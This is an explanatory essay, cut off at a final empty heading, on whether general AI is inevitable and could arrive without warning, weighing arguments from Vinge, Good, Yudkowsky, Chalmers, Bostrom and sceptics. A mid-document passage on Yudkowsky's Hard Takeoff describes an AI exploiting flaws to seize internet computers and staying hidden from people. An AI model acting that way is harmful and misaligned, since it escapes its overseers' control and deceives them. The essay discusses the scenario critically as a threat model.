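# Is advanced AI inevitable, and could it arrive without warning?

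## What do the claims of inevitability and of no warning say?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including work nobody prepared it for. Researchers have discussed it since the middle of the twentieth century without agreeing on whether it is inevitable or how much warning the world would get. People often claim both that nothing will prevent general AI and that it could arrive without warning.

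Put simply, the combined case is that computers and AI methods keep improving, and general AI would be worth so much to its owner that somebody will build it, whatever everyone else decides. In this view, the last step may be a small change to a program that looked unimpressive the day before, so nobody will expect it. Any research group might take that step, and since the result is software, it could copy itself over the internet before anyone had time to respond.

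The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made nearly all of these claims in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" to mean the point when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress. He argued that if it can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and fears it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else develops it first. He expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and imagined networked devices seeming to wake all at once. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

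The case contains four claims:

1. General AI will come.
2. Nobody will foresee its arrival.
3. Any research group might be the one that builds it.
4. A copy on the internet could spread before anyone reacted.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. General AI might come after a decade of steadily rising test scores, from one of only three companies rich enough to train it, and be too large to run outside their data centres. The combined case would then be right only about general AI arriving. Or a small laboratory might build it by accident and surprise everyone, but on a machine with no network connection. Someone who thinks general AI will never come can still accept that it would spread fast if it did.

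The claims are related. If general AI turns out to be cheap to build, outsiders will have fewer signs to watch for, so its arrival is more likely to surprise them. If it needs a building full of specialized chips, a copy that escapes human control could run in few other places.

### General AI, superintelligence and how a model is made

Definitions of general AI vary widely. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines it as a single system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program is intelligent but not general, and a chatbot that needs a person to direct every step is not autonomous. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) offers a practical test. He argues that existing systems are not general AI because none could write a business plan, found a company and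 grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive depend on how it is defined. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In February 2025 the median forecast for that question was October 2027, while the site's forecast for the "first general AI system" was July 2032, nearly five years later. The two questions differ mainly in how strict their criteria are. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the stricter criteria include controlling a robot as well as conversation, exam questions and programming, so a system that excelled at desk work could still fail. By July 2026 the forecasts had moved to August 2028 and October 2032, still more than four years apart. In the notes to one of its questions, Metaculus acknowledges that artificial general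 intelligence (AGI) is "rather difficult to precisely define".

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It need not arrive at the same time as general AI. On the February 2025 Metaculus page, users expected about 42 months between a weakly general system and the first superintelligent one. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

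Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the network scores better on a set of tasks. Running the model means applying the finished weights to new questions. Both need compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, while answering one question takes very little. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without training it again. Whether any research group could build general AI therefore depends mainly on how much compute training needs. How far a copy could spread depends on the file's size and how many machines could run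 it.

### Three senses of "inevitable"

People who call general AI inevitable may mean that it will happen some day if research continues. The writer Sam Harris made this claim in 2015, in Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* He reasoned that the human brain shows that matter can be generally intelligent, so we need only keep making better computers, "which we will, unless we destroy ourselves" or meet some other end. His argument depends on this work continuing, which he treats as nearly certain without arguing for it at length.

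Vinge made the stronger claim that no decision can prevent general AI. This requires a premise about people, roughly that competition will defeat every attempt at restraint, and no fact about brains or computers can establish that premise. He granted that the singularity might never come, either because thinking machines might prove impossible or because single neurons might do far more computing than most experts supposed. In the second case, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of the brain. But he denied that people would refrain from building general AI if they could. He thought they could still influence how it arrived, since "we are the initiators" and can set the starting conditions.

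Others mean only that general AI will happen soon. Someone can believe this without sharing Vinge's view. Aguirre, for example, thinks superintelligent AI is "rapidly approaching on our current path" but "far from inevitable", because governments could cap the compute used to train and run models, and a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Someone could also believe that general AI is centuries away and that nothing will stop it.

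Arguments about inevitability often shift between these senses. Evidence that AI is improving quickly supports "soon", but it doesn't help much in judging whether a ban would hold. A reader can also accept Harris's point about the brain without accepting Vinge's about governments.

### Whom a warning would reach

"Without warning" doesn't specify who lacks the warning. Developers are best placed to see a system coming, since they can test a model during training. Outside experts and governments depend on what developers publish, tell them or let them test, and on indirect evidence such as chip purchases. The public mostly learns of a system when it is released or from the news. Aguirre notes that AI companies have information the public lacks, and that some already have their next generation of systems. So general AI could surprise the public months after its developers learned of it.

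Vinge's version, in which even the researchers are surprised, is by far the strongest claim and the hardest to defend. He supported it only with a line of mock dialogue, about a team that was "just tweaking some parameters", and the expectation that an intellectual runaway would be fast. He also expected many earlier signs, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. People can know for years that something is coming and still be wrong about the month, and those years of notice may be all a government needs to prepare.

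### Where the claims come from

The idea that machines would quickly overtake people is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments; Muehlhauser, 2012).

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people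 ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the series won't run away if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. The argument starts with the machine already built, so it doesn't show that somebody must build one or that the building would come as a surprise. Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not come within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which counts against his sense of timing but leaves open whether such a machine will come some day.

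The ideas of a secret small team and a sudden spread owe more to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who began as an enthusiast and later became one of its best-known critics. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, an online announcement of his essay on the singularity, urged readers to get there "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed a "seed AI", a program at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, with 2010 as the target date. He thought this would take a whole industry and volunteers around the world, because a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. After helping to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added in a note that a private research team might do it with fewer resources than he had thought. He attributed this change of view to a better understanding of seed AI,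 though he had no working example. Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (drafted in 2006 and published by Oxford University Press in 2008) gives a better reason to expect surprise. He suggested that researchers might accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works. He wanted to explain how people could wrongly believe their AI to be friendly, but researchers who lacked this understanding would presumably also be poor judges of how close they were to general AI.

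The claim of rapid spread comes from *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008). If a steady outside effort improves an AI, its ability grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *y* is ability, *t* is time and *m* is a constant. If the AI's own ability drives the improvement, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and ability grows like compound interest, *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky expected a real feedback loop of this kind either to die out or to accelerate sharply, and thought a gradual course between the two unlikely. One reader objected in the comments that *m* can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow until someone estimates *m*. That seems right, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that any mathematics could predict the course in numbers.

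His example is an AI on a thousand processors, improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It searches machine code for flaws and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each improvement would then speed up the next. Elsewhere in the essay he pictures an AI expanding onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. But by his own figures, seizing computers in minutes would not immediately make an AI far more intelligent. Another reader pointed out that if runaway self-improvement cannot begin until an AI can write a textbook on AI, people might have years or decades of warning. The reply was that the AI could probably stay hidden.

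Harris brought the small-team scenario to a wider audience, writing that the moment of truth might find "ten young men in a room" with their energy drinks, wondering whether to flip a switch. This scene supports the combined claim that advanced AI is inevitable and could arrive without warning less than it seems to. The young men know what the switch does, so the developers have had warning, and they are still deciding whether to flip it, so the outcome could still be prevented, at least in that room. The scene also doesn't show that a small budget would be enough, since the ten could work for a company that spent billions on the system. Harris also worried about what Russia or China would do on learning that a Silicon Valley firm was about to succeed, which assumes that word gets out beforehand. Byrnes still defends a version of the small-group scenario, though he reports that most AI safety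 researchers now think it extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted.

### The strongest systems in late 2026

In March 2025 Aguirre named autonomy as the ability in which AI lagged, but it has since grown quickly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, though it used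 its own models to make the ratings. Some people now say that general AI is already here, but Help Net Security reported in September, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully.

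## If research continues, is general AI bound to come?

Anyone who says general AI will eventually come if research continues is claiming both that it is possible and that researchers will find out how to build it. The arguments that it is possible are fairly strong. It is harder to show that researchers will succeed, because plenty of things are possible that nobody will ever do.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. He gives two arguments for this conclusion, one based on the brain and the other on evolution.

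### Copying the brain

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate what goes on inside it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean only a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart do. Someone who denies that the brain is a machine in this sense probably has to believe that something nonphysical moves it. Chalmers finds little evidence for that, but he doesn't consider the question settled.

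Others have attacked the argument on narrower grounds. Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answers that an AI needn't be an ordinary computer, and that if the brain uses such a process, engineers could build a device that uses it too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That seems right here, because a machine that did everyone's intellectual work would change the world whether or not it understood anything.

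The argument depends most on the premise that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it with a claim about physics, that microscopic processes can be simulated to any degree of accuracy. He also cites the record of science, in which he sees no limit to progress in simulating biological machines. But the claim about physics only shows that simulation is possible in principle. To run one, a team would also have to measure a brain in enough detail, know which details matter and afford the computer. Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists found the estimates of when this would happen too optimistic.

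The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. One emulated person of average ability would count as AI by Chalmers's definition, but almost certainly couldn't do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Chalmers concedes that, beyond a certain point, copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy cleverer. He expects emulated brains on fast hardware to help people find another way to make AI cleverer.

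### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it before long. He reasons that people have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should manage it much faster.

Few scientists would dispute that evolution produced human intelligence, so the argument depends on the next step, that if evolution could do it, we can too. Chalmers lists several objections to this step, including that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He tries to strengthen the argument by saying instead that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes it easier to accept that humans could do the same, but anyone who suspects that evolution got lucky will now reject the claim about evolution instead.

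Our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it arose on their own planet, even if that happens on one planet in a trillion. Other clever animals are better evidence, because people could have existed without them. Crows and octopuses solve unfamiliar problems, and their ancestors split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, before any of the three lines was clever. That suggests the early steps toward intelligence weren't a fluke. It doesn't rule out luck in the last step, from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which has happened only once as far as anyone knows.

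Even if evolution needed luck to produce human intelligence, engineers may not, because they don't have to repeat its blind search. They can study the brains that evolution produced, and they can train a machine on what people have written, as developers of language models do.

### What "absent defeaters" covers

Both arguments show at most that people will be able to build general AI. Chalmers moves from that ability to an actual machine by definition. He reasons that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable, and he calls anything that stops them a defeater. Some defeaters are situational, such as war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as disinclination or active prevention, and he thinks these are the most likely.

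His claim still has content, because he doesn't let the phrase cover everything that might prevent AI. If the problem turned out to be too hard for human beings, his conclusion would be false. But he admits that the line between a defeater and a false premise is blurred. If emulating a brain took more electricity than the world could generate, one could call that an unfavourable circumstance, which would leave the argument intact, or a sign that people never had the capacity, which would make a premise false. There would be no AI in either case. The statement "absent defeaters, there will be AI" is compatible with there never being any.

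### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, made a similar claim about technology in general. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposed the technological completion conjecture: if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. General AI would be one of those capabilities.

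Bostrom's conjecture assumes less than Chalmers does. It requires only that science and engineering as a whole continue, whereas Chalmers's conclusion no longer holds if people decide against AI in particular. The conjecture therefore implies that a world that gave up AI research but kept everything else would still develop general AI eventually. Bostrom offered this strong claim as a conjecture. He noted that it would be false if some physically possible technology stayed out of reach however long people tried. It would also be false if people could have developed some technology but never did.

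These are the points in dispute about general AI. Someone who thinks it may be too difficult to build, or that the world could hold off for good, already rejects the conjecture in this case, so citing it won't persuade them. The conjecture depends most on the assumption that people will find whatever can be found if they try for long enough.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish writers such as Vinge, who think technology will inevitably transform humanity, from those who think it is only likely to. They place Bostrom in the more cautious group because he made the transformation depend on present trends continuing and on superintelligence proving feasible. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has tried hardest to remove such conditions. He accepts that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as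 a whole stays exponential. He traces this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. But even a pattern that long can't guarantee that a successor will be ready when today's technology levels off, so Kurzweil's argument depends on trends continuing as much as Bostrom's does.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have something close to a proof that people cannot build general AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, so a thinking machine is possible in principle. But they argue that building one by training it on examples would take more time and data than anyone could ever have.

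They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with access to flawless records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to use these samples to find a program, *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a roughly human way. The standard is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the human-like ones in situation *s*. A program that picks at random gets it right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|, and Dr. Ingenia's program has only to do slightly better:

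Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The length of a situation's description is *n*. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. A suitable program certainly exists, and Dr. Ingenia needs only a similarly small chance of finding one. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

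Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work of solving it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. The proof uses a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. Someone can draw examples from an unknown source of yes-or-no questions and answers, and has to work out whether a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They know in advance that one of the two is true.

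If a tractable method for Dr. Ingenia's task existed, it could also be used to solve the puzzle. One could give it the puzzle's examples, have it produce a number of programs, and test the best of them on fresh examples. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there is none. But the puzzle is intractable, so there can be no such method. Strictly, the puzzle is "NP-hard", meaning that a fast solution to it would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems, none of which has a known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe that no fast solution exists, though nobody has proved it.

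Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They consider today's systems "decoys" that look human only in undemanding tests.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof at the step that feeds the puzzle's examples to Dr. Ingenia's method. The method only needs to work on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it works on examples from any fast program, including examples as patternless as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour is far more orderly. Someone predicting people's chess moves, for example, can rule out nearly all the illegal ones. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on the puzzle, in which case the contradiction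 does not arise.

He illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify in 2012. The mathematics stays the same if photographs and labels replace situations and behaviours, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Programs can learn such tasks because their design favours some patterns over others, which researchers call inductive bias, and a good design suits the data. The proof doesn't rule out a design that suits human behaviour.

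A defender might reply that human behaviour does contain the hard cases, because people can carry out any algorithm, including ones with random-looking results. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a learner that saw the paper would have an easier task. The defender would also need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

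This reply seems to defeat the theorem as a proof about AI, because a problem can be intractable in general and easy in the cases that matter. The theorem's standard for success is also very low, and language models already pick plausible next words far more often than chance would allow, which is a reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real people. No single result can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but the success of language models suggests that human behaviour is among the easier cases. Even a repaired theorem wouldn't rule out brain emulation, because a team emulating a brain would have much more information than samples of its owner's behaviour.

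Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that we can't say a search is bound to succeed in practice without a method that will find the object in a realistic time, and that nobody has shown they have one for general AI. Guerzhoy doesn't address this in his reply, but he agrees that there is no proof that general AI is inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

### The argument from complex systems

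Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further, holding that no machine will ever achieve general AI. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can obtain an adequate model of anything as complex as a human being in its surroundings. They are materialists, and their argument does not depend on speed or hardware.

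Landgrebe and Smith's reason is that such systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history is the same as the average across all possible histories, so the past is a fair guide to the future. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player loses about 5% a round in the long run, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, and almost everyone ends up with next to nothing. Machine learning relies on the cases a system meets in use resembling those in its training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that new kinds of case always keep arising in human life, so success in training doesn't guarantee success in use.

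Landgrebe and Smith also reject brain emulation, because simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a fair warning against assuming that we will be able to do whatever is possible in principle. But Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour, and nobody has shown that those depend on every particle. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, but a living person also follows only one path and still copes.

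Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to new situations without preparation. The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of itself or its surroundings, so perhaps a machine could too. This possibility is a problem for their whole argument. They have shown that learning from past data is not guaranteed to work, but they have not shown that it must fail.

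They predict that machines will not cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training material, and people can check this. They are right that test scores can mislead. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming test, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But a new theorem can't have been in the training data, so OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 count against the prediction, unless their results turn out to be less new than they look.

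### Impossible, or impossible by today's methods

Many sceptics claim only that present methods won't produce general AI. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's September 2026 article *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

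He has given an arithmetical reason in lectures since 2023. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, and current models can check their work and go back to fix mistakes. Claude Mythos Preview presumably had to recover from many mistakes to finish the longest tasks in METR's tests.

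His other objection is that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching the world and acting in it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a route to human-level AI in which machines learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to plan. He has often said that machines will one day surpass people, but if his objection is right, general AI needs a fundamentally different approach and will probably take longer.

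These two kinds of scepticism are easy to confuse. A task that language models keep failing is evidence for LeCun's view, but it hardly supports Landgrebe and Smith's claim, which covers every machine anyone could build. Chalmers's case doesn't depend on language models either. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he left open emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning as routes.

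### How much "eventually" promises

Even if general AI is possible, researchers who keep looking for a way to build it won't necessarily find one. Whether they do depends on how their chances of success change over time.

If general AI has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the probability of a century without it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that it arrives within the century is therefore about 87%, and that chance approaches 100% over more centuries. People usually mean this when they say general AI will arrive "eventually".

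Suppose instead that the yearly chance of general AI arriving starts at 2% but halves every decade, perhaps because researchers use up the best ideas and the money goes elsewhere. The yearly chances then add up to a limited total, 10 × (2% + 1% + 0.5% + …) = 40%. The probability that general AI ever comes is a little lower, about one third, because each year's chance applies only if it hasn't already arrived. Nearly all of that third falls within the first forty years, so later years add little.

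General AI can be certain to arrive eventually even if its chance of arriving shrinks every year. This is true if the chance is 1 in 50 this year, 1 in 51 next year, 1 in 52 the year after and so on, although it halves in fifty years and keeps falling. Arrival is certain only if the running total of the yearly chances grows without limit.

| Yearly chance of general AI | Arrives within a century | Ever arrives |
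|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 87% | approaches 100% |
| 1 in 50, then 1 in 51, 1 in 52 and so on | 67% | approaches 100% |
| 2%, halving every decade | 33% | 33% |

Defeaters lower these figures. If the yearly chance of general AI stays at 2%, but there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that ends research for good, general AI comes first in only about 80% of cases, however long people wait. Someone who also sees a 10% chance that general AI is impossible would put the chance at about 72%.

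All these numbers are invented, and we can't get real ones from the philosophical arguments. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100 and would have been surprised to see it before 2040, but he based those dates on his judgment of the state of research, and neither follows from his premises. His arguments make it likely that general AI is possible, and attempts to prove otherwise have not succeeded. Whether the yearly chance stays as high depends partly on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows, and partly on whether people keep funding the research, which they can decide to stop doing.

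## If some groups refuse to build it, will others build it anyway?

Groups able to build general AI may decide not to. A common argument is that their decision would make no difference, because somebody else would build it. Vinge made this argument about governments in 1993, and people at AI companies often make it about their competitors.

The argument that others will build it anyway combines two claims: that if one group stops, another will take its place, and that all the groups together couldn't stop. A driver who stays off a busy road hardly changes the traffic, but the town can still close the road. Similarly, a company may be right that quitting alone would achieve little, but it doesn't follow that a law binding every company would fail.

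### Technological determinism

"Technological determinism" can mean that technology develops along a course that human choices hardly alter, or that a society's technology shapes how its people live and who holds power over them. The online essay *Water Above the Ocean* defends the second view with the example of rice, which needs irrigation that somebody has to fund and control. The example doesn't support the first view, because it gives no reason to think that people had to grow rice.

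In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner thought that technologies come in a fixed order, so no society could reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it had mastered electricity. His main reasons were that people can't build what they don't yet understand, and that they need the skills and industries to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in the first century, but a useful steam engine needs large, accurate iron cylinders. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to one in the eighteenth century.

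Heilbroner applied this order only to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". He thought rewards and policies partly determine where technology advances. Interchangeable parts, for example, failed to catch on in France and England, where there was little government or market interest, but succeeded in America with government support. So his order implies that general AI couldn't come before the computer, but not that a society with computers has to build general AI. He also thought technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, when markets and science push technology forward but public control over it is still rudimentary.

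In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of technological determinism. Some people mean that the laws of nature and the state of the world allow only one future for technology, whatever anyone wants. Others mean that people value efficiency so highly that they let technology run its own course, though they could stop if their values changed. Still others mean only that inventions have consequences nobody foresaw. Bimber thought only the first deserved the name. Vinge's argument doesn't fit any of the three well, because it depends on people wanting an advantage over their rivals.

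In 2015 Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, used the term "military–economic adaptationism" for the way such rivalry could produce a nearly fixed course. States and companies that adopt a powerful technology can conquer, outsell or intimidate those that don't. Some of those left behind disappear, while others see the danger and copy their rivals. Eventually nearly all the survivors use the technology, even if most would have preferred a world without it. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, for example, its government built railways, arsenals and a modern navy within a few decades.

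Dafoe used this idea to reconcile determinists with historians who find human choices wherever they look closely. Both can be right, because people may have real choices about the design of one machine or the policy of one decade, while competition removes most of the resulting differences over a century.

The mechanism works only if competition is severe and the technology helps whoever adopts it. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that the severity of competition between states varies with the structure of the international system, and that leaders are more eager to speed up adoption when competition is stronger. They study how states adopt technologies, most of which come from abroad, so their argument has more to do with how general AI would spread between countries than with whether anyone has to build it in the first place.

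General AI might not help its builder either. A country that built general AI it couldn't control could end up worse off than one that waited. Selection would then favour restraint, but only if some countries survived the mistake and learned from it. Until then, leaders would be acting on possibly mistaken expectations of what general AI would do for them.

### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human work, make one of the fullest recent cases for determinism about AI in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that any barriers people put in its way will only delay its arrival at the bottom. They think that each invention depends on earlier ones, as in the "tech tree" of a strategy game, and that people discover this tree rather than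 design it.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that only assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In their view, a country that refused such machines would fall far behind the rest of the world. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

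They argue that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, as nuclear weapons did. In their view, the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning, offer no such advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Human cloning has been possible for only about one generation, and it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage.

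This rule is plausible but hard to test. Whenever people have given up a technology, a defender of the rule can say that the technology's advantage must have been too small or too slow. A fair test would require estimating the advantage before knowing whether restraint succeeded. For general AI, that estimate would probably be very high, so if the rule is right, it is a serious reason to doubt that a ban would last.

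Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. He grants that it coordinates poorly now, but thinks it is improving and that a civilization that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. If institutions improve, the failures of past restrictions are weaker evidence that future ones will fail. But Kulveit would need to show that institutions will improve before general AI is built, because later improvements would come too late to prevent it.

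### Inventions that people made more than once

Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on multiple discovery, in which people independently make the same discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If Hall or Bell had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium and telephones at about the same time.

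In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people seemed to have made independently. In 1961 Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases that he had examined with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and a few had more. Merton argued that even most discoveries with a single discoverer would have had others, because scientists usually drop a project when somebody else publishes the answer. He thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

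The historian of science Derek de Solla Price found in 1963 that a very simple model gives figures close to Merton's counts. Imagine a thousand people picking apples blindfold from a tree with a thousand apples, each reaching for one at random. On average, two people will reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, while 368 apples will remain on the tree. Price chose the number of apples himself, so the close match is partly luck. His pickers reach only once, whereas real researchers can come back for discoveries they missed. Still, his model shows that multiple discoveries could be common even if researchers missed more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

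The lists also leave out every technology that people could have built but didn't, because they include only things that were invented. So we can't use them to estimate how often people hold back.

Hall and Héroult were both in their early twenties and needed little more than chemicals, a furnace and electricity. Many people could try the same thing, and nobody needed permission. But few organisations can attempt a project that needs thousands of staff and billions of dollars. Each needs approval from a board or a government, and they watch one another closely. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but it copied the American design with the help of spies. When a second group succeeds by copying the first, that is much weaker evidence that it would have succeeded alone.

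Particle physics is a good example of what happens when one group gives up on building a big machine. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator in Texas. European physicists and their partners went ahead with the smaller Large Hadron Collider and used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012, which was the main discovery the Americans had hoped to make. But no one has built an accelerator as powerful as the one Congress cancelled. The Large Hadron Collider has reached only about a third of the energy planned for the Texas machine.

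Ideas about AI spread quickly through papers and people changing jobs, but training a leading model takes a great deal of money, so AI seems to fall somewhere between aluminium and particle accelerators. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's chip sales that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This short gap supports their view that invention follows quickly once the means exist. But investors were eager to fund AI during those years, and no government blocked it.

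### How much history converges

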